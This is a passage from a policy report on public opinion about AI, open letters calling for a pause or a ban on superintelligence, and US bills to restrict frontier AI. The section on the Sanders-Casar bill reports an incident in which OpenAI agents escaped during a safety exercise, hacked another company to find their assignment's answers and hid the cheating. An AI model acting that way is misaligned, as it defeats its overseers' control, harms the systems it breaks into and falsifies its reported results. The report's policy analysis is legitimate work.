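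Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) says that 46 per cent of Australians think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, and that Australians "don't want to pull the handbrake on innovation". Minderoo is campaigning for AI safety rules, so it has a reason to present those rules as moderate but no obvious reason to play down public alarm.

### Hopeful and nervous publics

The largest international surveys measure feelings about AI. One of them, an annual survey by the polling company Ipsos, covered 32 countries in 2026. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Britain is among the more nervous countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62 per cent of Britons are nervous about products and services that use AI, compared with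 an average of 50 per cent across the 32 countries, and that only 29 per cent are excited. In Japan, more people were excited (47 per cent) than anxious (31 per cent), according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026).

People can be both excited and nervous, or neither. Among people under 35, Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) gives averages of 56 per cent excited and 52 per cent nervous. These add up to 108 per cent, so at least 8 per cent were both. In Japan the two figures add up to 78 per cent, so at least 22 per cent were neither.

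Pew Research Center's survey of 25 countries in spring 2025 suggests that the regional contrast is less clear. Pew asked people whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI's growing role in daily life, or felt both equally. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned, 16 per cent were more excited and 42 per cent felt both equally (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*).

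Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that only 16 per cent of South Koreans and 19 per cent of Indians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with about half of Americans and Italians. Brazil was among the most worried countries, along with Australia and Greece, according to IT-Online, which makes it harder to describe Latin America as hopeful. People who were mainly excited weren't the largest group in any of the 25 countries, so South Koreans and Indians are more accurately described as unworried than enthusiastic.

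These attitudes have also been fairly stable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI products made 52 per cent of respondents nervous in Ipsos's 2025 survey of 30 countries, close to the 50 per cent in the 2026 survey. Both surveys came before the AI executives' warnings of September 2026, so they can't show whether those warnings changed attitudes abroad.

### Why worry is not support for a pause

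Where there are no polls on a pause, a country's feelings about AI are unlikely to predict its support for one. In the YouGov study, those feelings didn't seem to predict support even for ordinary regulation, which is less drastic. Spain had the most positive public of the countries surveyed, yet 73 per cent of Spaniards wanted regulation even if it slowed development. Germans were evenly split on AI, and only 59 per cent of them said the same.

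Many people who worry about AI have in mind harms that a pause would not stop. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten of the UK public worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Britain's statistics agency, the ONS (2026), lists fake news (81 per cent) and the use of personal data without consent (77 per cent) among the harms people reported. Existing models can already cause all of these harms. Halting the training of larger models might keep the problems from getting worse, but employers could go on replacing staff with the models they have.

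Even worry that AI threatens human survival is hard to interpret. In a YouGov survey of 1,287 UK adults, 75 per cent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but only 29 per cent were very concerned. In summer 2025 YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. On average, 13 per cent picked robots or AI, compared with 14 per cent for the bees dying out and 61 per cent for nuclear war. English and colleagues infer that people are unlikely to see AI as an existential threat. That goes a bit far, since anyone who considered AI the fourth most likely cause could not include it in their top three. But the two results show that most of the concern is mild, or at least that people consider other dangers more likely.

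People can also want a limit on AI but doubt that anyone could enforce it. Three-quarters of Canadians in the Angus Reid Institute survey said no government is equipped to regulate AI quickly enough, and 80 per cent of Britons in Diffusion's survey distrusted their government's ability to control it. Such doubts could make a simple ban more attractive than detailed rules, or make any attempt to limit AI seem pointless, but neither survey included a question about this.

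How much AI matters to voters abroad is also unclear. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of the more than 18,000 people in a 15-country Public First poll ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. When the ONS asked in June 2026 about the issues facing Britain today, the top answers were the cost of living, the National Health Service and the economy. Voters may well expect AI to become a big issue without yet treating it as one. Diffusion found that people leaving the governing Labour Party were markedly more worried about AI than those staying, but that doesn't mean they left because of AI.

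### China and the missing polls

Chinese opinion matters to this debate because opponents of an American pause argue that China would carry on, but the evidence on it is poor. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an older review of surveys, reports that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. This general attitude doesn't indicate whether Chinese people would accept a pause if other countries joined one.

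Polls may make the Chinese public look keener on AI than it is. Respondents know that the government promotes AI and punishes some kinds of dissent, and may not want to tell a stranger that national policy is dangerous. They may also answer a state body, a domestic company and a foreign university differently. Online panels tend to reach younger, better-educated city dwellers, who are often the people most comfortable with new technology. But worry is also low in South Korea, where people can criticise the government freely, which suggests that some of the enthusiasm in China is real.

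The surveys described here give no usable figures on support for a pause, a ban on superintelligence or a compute cap in China, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France or Germany. All seven have AI industries, and any international agreement to halt frontier development would need several of them to join. National pollsters may have asked about these policies in one or two of these countries. Until comparable results are available, claims that the world wants a pause are based on American polls and two British ones.

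## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the open letters before it

Unlike anonymous poll respondents, people who sign an open letter can expect others to hold them to it. Since 2023, tens of thousands have signed calls to pause frontier AI or prohibit superintelligence. The signatories include several of the most eminent AI scientists, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former president of Ireland. The serving ministers and heads of government who could impose such limits have signed milder texts or none at all.

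### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months was a short time for this work, and the letter didn't specify whether labs could resume training if it was unfinished.

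The signatories also came close to endorsing a limit on compute. OpenAI had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast the compute used to train new models grows, and the signatories replied, "That point is now." But they defined the pause itself by how powerful a model was, which is hard to know before training it. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred instead to models "larger than GPT-4". Size is easier to measure, though OpenAI had not disclosed the size of GPT-4.

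The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that it had no impact on the industry's pace. Although Musk signed the letter, his own company, xAI, used more than 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3 less than two years later.

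In *The Pause Letter* (2024), Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, credited the letter with starting a global debate. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi argues that the letter did harm because critics have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI and to claim that these people want a pause, when most of them don't.

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. More than 350 people had signed at launch, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google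 DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta at the time, did not sign.

The sentence contained no call for a law, pause or other specific measure, which helps explain why the people running the labs could sign it. Campaigners could still cite their signatures. In defending the 2025 Statement, Russell argued that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction.

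### What the 2025 Statement demands

The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, together with a poll. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, a much stronger demand than the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction. Unlike the pause letter, it would let developers keep training more powerful models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a repost of the launch announcement, presented this as an alternative to slowing AI down, in which companies would keep building controllable tools for health, energy and education.

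The prohibition would stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first condition requires more than agreement that safe superintelligence is possible, because scientists could agree on that and still doubt that a company racing its rivals will build it safely. The Pro-Human Declaration of March 2026, as reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions but changes "will be done" to "can be done", which is easier to satisfy.

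The signatories disagree about whether the prohibition should ever end. Bengio's comment in the launch announcement discussed how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating it immoral and completely unnecessary. Russell denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. All of them could sign the same text because signatories can expect the conditions for lifting the prohibition to be met in a few years or never.

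### How many people have signed

The available totals come from Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's websites, and two of its newsletters, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* and *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025).

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
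| 22 October 2025, at launch | More than 800 | Nation Thailand |
| 22 October 2025, later that day | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
| End of October 2025 | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
| End of November 2025 | More than 120,000 | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
| July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute, Statement website |
| August 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, open letters page |

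The last three figures are inconsistent. The counter on the Statement's website may have stopped updating, since 71,390 would be a plausible total for early November 2025, or the institute may include signatures from other petitions in its larger totals. If the larger totals are right, about nine in ten signatures came within the first six weeks. Even 71,390 is more than twice the pause letter's total.

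### Scientists, former officials and celebrities

The computer scientists are the most relevant signatories on whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Besides Bengio, Hinton and Russell, they include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so opponents can't easily attribute the concern to ignorance of the technology. But they don't represent a consensus, and The Decoder described the field as deeply divided. Most of them had also signed earlier letters, so a new letter with Bengio's name on it adds little to what was already known about scientific opinion.

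The institute counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories at launch and eight by the end of October. Of the five, only Hinton received the prize for work on AI. Frank Wilczek and John Mather are physicists, Daron Acemoğlu is an economist and Beatrice Fihn led a campaign against nuclear weapons. Their signatures are evidence that concern has spread well beyond computer science, but their prizes don't make them authorities on controlling AI.

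The former officials' signatures matter more on national security, the usual ground for rejecting a ban. Mike Mullen chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice was Obama's national security adviser. Both must know the argument that restraint would help China, and they signed anyway. The Statement didn't require them to say what they would want if China refused to join.

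Two less famous security officials also added comments. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, wrote that AI with the capacity to be smarter, faster and stronger than humanity, and just as lethal, "must not be unleashed" until developers and their funders know it cannot escape human control. That is close to the Statement's demand, although "unleashed" may mean released rather than built. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, warned against superintelligence "without proper safeguards", which is milder than the text he signed.

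Seven former members of Congress from both parties had also signed by the end of October. Zvi lists a sitting member, Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, among the signatories who commented. In his comment, Beyer asked developers and policymakers to "consider the potential danger" and did not mention a prohibition.

Celebrities such as Prince Harry, Meghan, will.i.am and Kate Bush add a lot of publicity but little evidence about AI. Other public figures can reach audiences that computer scientists don't. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes Moore as one of President Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed alongside Rice, an unusual combination of right and left. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed, although his signature isn't an endorsement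 by the Catholic Church. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, which seems right.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, are not among the Statement's announced signatories, though researchers at their companies are. The staff letter of July 2026, which Nolan reported, asked only for the means to slow down. No serving minister or head of government was announced as a signatory of the Statement either. White House officials were openly hostile to such warnings. In the weeks around the launch, according to Transformer, one dismissed "existential risk" from AI and another accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering".

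### Objections and the case for a vague text

The Statement's introduction defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, though critics complain that the Statement doesn't define it. The launch announcement required only "most" tasks, so a system that beat everyone at 60 per cent of them would meet only the announcement's definition. Neither definition comes with a test. Semafor reported the demand as a ban on research that could *lead* to superintelligence, which might cover much of what frontier labs already do.

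The Statement also names no compute level, regulator or penalty. The pause letter, by contrast, used GPT-4 as a benchmark and asked for a pause of at least six months. Under the Statement, a developer could keep scaling up, insist that each new model falls short of superintelligence, and claim to comply. Zvi reads the text as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. That reading is more practical, but someone would still have to estimate the chance before each training run.

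Public buy-in is even harder to define. The Statement doesn't specify which country's public has to agree, or whether a poll would be enough. American support for a ban varies widely with the alternatives pollsters offer, so both sides could cite a favourable survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5 per cent supported unregulated development in the institute's poll. That 95 per cent would include anyone who favours racing ahead under strict safety rules. One reader of Zvi's blog doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

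Dean Ball, the policy analyst who objected to the missing detail, also had a more serious objection about enforcement. Without global coordination, he thinks, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. Coordination would create an organisation powerful enough to stop everyone, which he considers worse. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Zvi replied that people who think superintelligence is far away, as Krishnan does, should expect a prohibition to have very little effect for years. That is a fair reply to Krishnan, but it doesn't apply to people who expect superintelligence soon.

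Ball was most troubled by the condition that the ban last until superintelligence is proven safe, which the organisers probably meant as a concession. He could not see how existing research would continue under such a ban, and said he would have stayed silent had the text simply been "we shouldn't do this ever". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. But Ball's concern is a real one, since scientists would probably need experiments on increasingly capable systems to reach a consensus on safety, and a strict prohibition could rule those experiments out.

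The defence is that the Statement was never a draft law. According to its introduction, it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. When a view is common knowledge, the people who hold it also know that others hold it. A legislator who worries about superintelligence but expects ridicule might speak up after seeing Mullen's name on the list. Tegmark compared the Statement to early demands to ban child labour, which campaigners made before anyone had settled the legal definition of "child" or "labour".

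Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement, and the comparison does fail on this point. Banning child labour protects a country's own children whatever its neighbours do, but a country that bans superintelligence alone remains exposed to whatever other countries build. Still, the Statement's defenders were right that details could come later. Researchers have since drafted an international agreement that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

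### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, a month before the Statement. The campaign attracted more former national leaders than the Statement did. Its *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) listed more than 200 people, including nine former heads of state or ministers. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, later listed more than 300 people, including 11 former heads of state or ministers. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

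The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning AI uses or behaviours that no country would permit, and to enforce them. The campaign deliberately endorses no particular red line. Some of its examples have little to do with superintelligence, such as keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions. Others would restrict development directly, such as bans on AI that can significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation and on AI that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it.

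| Former official | Former post | Text endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Mullen | Chairman, US Joint Chiefs of Staff | Statement on Superintelligence |
| Susan Rice | US national security adviser | Statement on Superintelligence |
| Mary Robinson | President of Ireland | Both |
| Juan Manuel Santos | President of Colombia | Red Lines |
| Enrico Letta | Prime minister of Italy | Red Lines |
| Francisco Sagasti | President of Peru | Red Lines |
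| Ahmet Üzümcü | Head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Red Lines |

Üzümcü has the most relevant experience of enforcing a ban, because he ran the body that verifies the destruction of chemical weapons. The Red Lines organisers suggest a similar arrangement for AI, with a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body to check compliance. But Üzümcü and the others endorsed only the call for an agreement with enforcement, which is not evidence that Santos or Letta supports banning superintelligence.

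The campaign's narrower request also attracted signatories closer to power, including serving members of the European Parliament and the House of Lords, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. A signatory who cares only about autonomous weapons can support the campaign without wanting any limit on frontier training. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have announced no such agreement.

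Other appeals by prominent people also ask for less than a prohibition. In March 2026, The Elders' *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026) ("Governments must act now to govern AI in the public interest") called for urgent regulation and rejected the idea that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. Santos chairs The Elders, a group of former leaders, and Robinson is a member. That July, Nobel laureates gathered near Rome called for global safeguards, as Dumont (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a Center for AI Safety campaign fronted by online video creators, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

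### What serving leaders have signed

In September 2026, 22 serving leaders and foreign ministers signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They included the German chancellor, the Canadian and Australian prime ministers and the president of the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not propose a pause, a prohibition or a compute cap. The list of signatories published on 21 September included nobody representing the United States, China, Britain or France.

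A week later, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*. He called the proposal for an institution an excellent first step but wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, until research has made it safe. He also asked governments to invest in hardware verification, which could let countries check how others use their AI chips, so that China and the United States might one day join a deal. If the technology works, it could weaken Ball's objection, because countries might be able to check on one another without giving a single global authority control of AI.

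## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and its backers in Congress

US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI and, in effect, temporarily cap compute. Its penalties include prison terms. It has not become law, and other members of Congress who want to regulate frontier AI have mostly backed milder bills.

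### What the bill would do

Sanders and Casar's main example of the danger is a security failure at OpenAI that became public in July. More than 1,000 of the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) got onto the internet by themselves and worked together to break the restrictions on them, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents escaped during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

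The sponsors also quote the companies' promises. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it would pause scaling or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made similar commitments in 2025. Sanders and Casar present the bill as enforcing these promises. It would go further, because it would take away the companies' power to decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to continue.

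*Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) and *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) describe three overlapping classes of AI, each with its own rule.

| Class | Definition | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
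| AI with a "precursor" trait | Shows any one of six listed traits that could lead to superintelligence | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
| Advanced AI | Trained with 10^25 or more operations | Pause until a new department is staffed and has set rules, then federal approval |

The definition of superintelligence narrowed during September. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the text introduced three weeks later, a system must outperform humans. That would seem to exclude artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly equals human reasoning, from the first half of the definition. An AGI could still fall under the second half if it could disempower humanity or showed a precursor trait.

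The six precursor traits include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary of the bill defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, which is essentially the EU's threshold. Developers above it would have to stop, not just test and report as they do in Europe, so the threshold would work as a compute cap while the pause lasted. The cap would be low, since dozens of existing models already exceed it and a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach it in about three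 days.

The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The president could therefore shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly and having it write lax rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

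Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. *Reason* objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Covering recklessness matters more for AI than for most products because developers often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

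The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls, but the American pause would take effect whether or not other countries agreed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Sanders compared the task to President Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The comparison supports negotiating with China but is a poor argument for pausing first, because Reagan negotiated with American missiles already deployed in Europe.

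### Does it ban today's models?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier labs have already developed. In announcing the bill, the sponsors wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are precursor traits under the bill, and a model with either one would be illegal.

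OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and the company's president said it might qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If so, Astra would have met the 3 September definition of superintelligence, which required only that a system match human performance. Under the later text, whether Astra qualifies depends on which humans the regulator compares it with. It probably outperforms an average adult at a wide range of written and technical tasks, but probably not the best specialist in each field, and nobody has shown that it could disempower humanity.

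The precursor traits are a much lower bar. OpenAI's agents seem to have shown two of them, hacking and deception, in the July incident, when they broke into another company's systems and tried to conceal their cheating. It would be hard to argue that a newer model from the same company lacks both.

Whether current models "automate or greatly accelerate" research is more debatable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but thinks the word "automate" settles the matter. It may not, because a court could decide that a model automates research only if it can do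 all of it without human researchers.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and has spoken enthusiastically about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. The bill would indeed not pause models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but Reason's complaint is about the precursor ban, not the pause. According to the 3 September summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and only superintelligence itself would have to be destroyed. This is a better answer to Reason, because a developer might be able to keep a model after training the hacking ability out of it, if that can be done reliably.

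The sponsors also seem to want the bill to cover today's models. Casar described current models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and Sanders called it irresponsible to let companies make their products even more advanced. So Reason is probably right about the bill's scope, but whether this is a flaw depends on how dangerous current models are. Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because governments restrict nuclear weapons on the same basis and few people would want them to wait for harm first.

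The ban on possession is harder to defend. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them on their own computers. If such a model showed one precursor trait, both its developer and anyone who kept a copy would apparently be breaking the law.

### Endorsers and sympathetic critics

Reports of the launch named no congressional sponsors besides Sanders and Casar. But according to Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, progressives in Congress see the ban as a top priority for both legislation and potential Democratic presidential candidates. The sponsors can also cite the Data for Progress poll in which 68 per cent of likely voters backed a pause combined with a ban.

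Cappelletti reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and objects to taking the gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. He supported a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future", a weaker commitment than the permanent ban in the bill. Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer, and neither endorsement shows that a company supports the bill.

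Other people who share the sponsors' concern refused to support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier, Steinhauser had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with still more of the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and wants a federal AI agency, but he considers a permanent, unilateral ban excessive. He was responding to the 3 September announcement, so the narrower definition might have eased some of his concern. It would not have removed his objection, because the ban is still permanent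 and would apply whether or not other countries adopted one.

Marcus did not object to Sanders's post on X that day, which called for an immediate global pause and did not mention a permanent ban. Sanders's language has varied since. On 23 September, he told the Associated Press that it doesn't take a genius to say "slow it down", but said in a statement that someone racing towards a cliff hits the brakes and doesn't just ease off the gas. The first remark, heard alone, suggests a slowdown, which is much less than the bill would require.

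### Prospects and the narrower ban

Cappelletti judged that the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much less sweeping rules. Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

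Casar now also wants a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In early November, a day after METR released its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a very important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support. He said RSI should not go on unabated "until we have better control", which is closer to a pause than a permanent ban.

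It is hard to decide what such a bill would forbid. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But according to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A ban on AI that designs its successor without human help would not affect most current research, whereas a ban on any AI that greatly speeds up research might stop engineers from using the coding tools they already have. Casar's bill would need to set a limit between these two, and a regulator would have to check what companies do inside their research departments.

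Newsweek reported that in a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban. He had also tried to slow AI by restricting data centres. In March 2026, he introduced in the Senate the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws protecting the public from AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, joined him in announcing it (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill would limit how much computing power companies could add but not how much they could use to train one model, so it is not a compute cap. Companies could keep training larger models in their existing data centres.

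### Bills to block dangerous models

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would ban a class of AI or override stronger state laws.

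| Proposal | Main backers | Main difference from the others | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | No release of an advanced model without approval | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |

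Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI and MONITOR the strongest and most comprehensive AI legislation to date. The Sanders-Casar bill is stricter, but they leave it out of their list of three serious proposals, presumably because it has little chance of passing.

The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to a slowdown because it would set binding limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Beyer, one of its three backers, signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, but the draft would not prohibit developing superintelligence. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the training compute of frontier language models would increase about elevenfold in that time.

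The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law, so it would be a smaller change than it sounds. A company could presumably still train a model and use it internally while waiting for approval, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill also covers internal deployment.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill with Trahan and four other members on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's requirements for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with uniform national standards to avoid differing state laws. The sponsors developed it in seven weeks from the discussion draft of a much larger bill,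 according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

In remarks published in Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supported the original FRONTIER Act, argued that AI moves faster than any law and that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". A fixed cap of 10^25 operations would have this problem, because as computing gets cheaper it would restrict more and more developers, including some whose models were far behind the frontier.

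Still, Sanders and Casar have a strong argument against relying on tests before release. OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety exercise, before anyone could have used the results to block them. If a future system were dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe during testing, a regulator who waited for the results would act too late. The rival bills make more sense if developers can contain a model long enough to find out what it can do, because the government can then stop the dangerous models and let people use the rest.

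### Other members of Congress

Few other members have called for anything as drastic. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat and the ranking member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in September that "we urgently need an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement could help verify a future pause, but it would not itself stop development.

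The same month, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) and Mike Lawler (R-New York) introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary.

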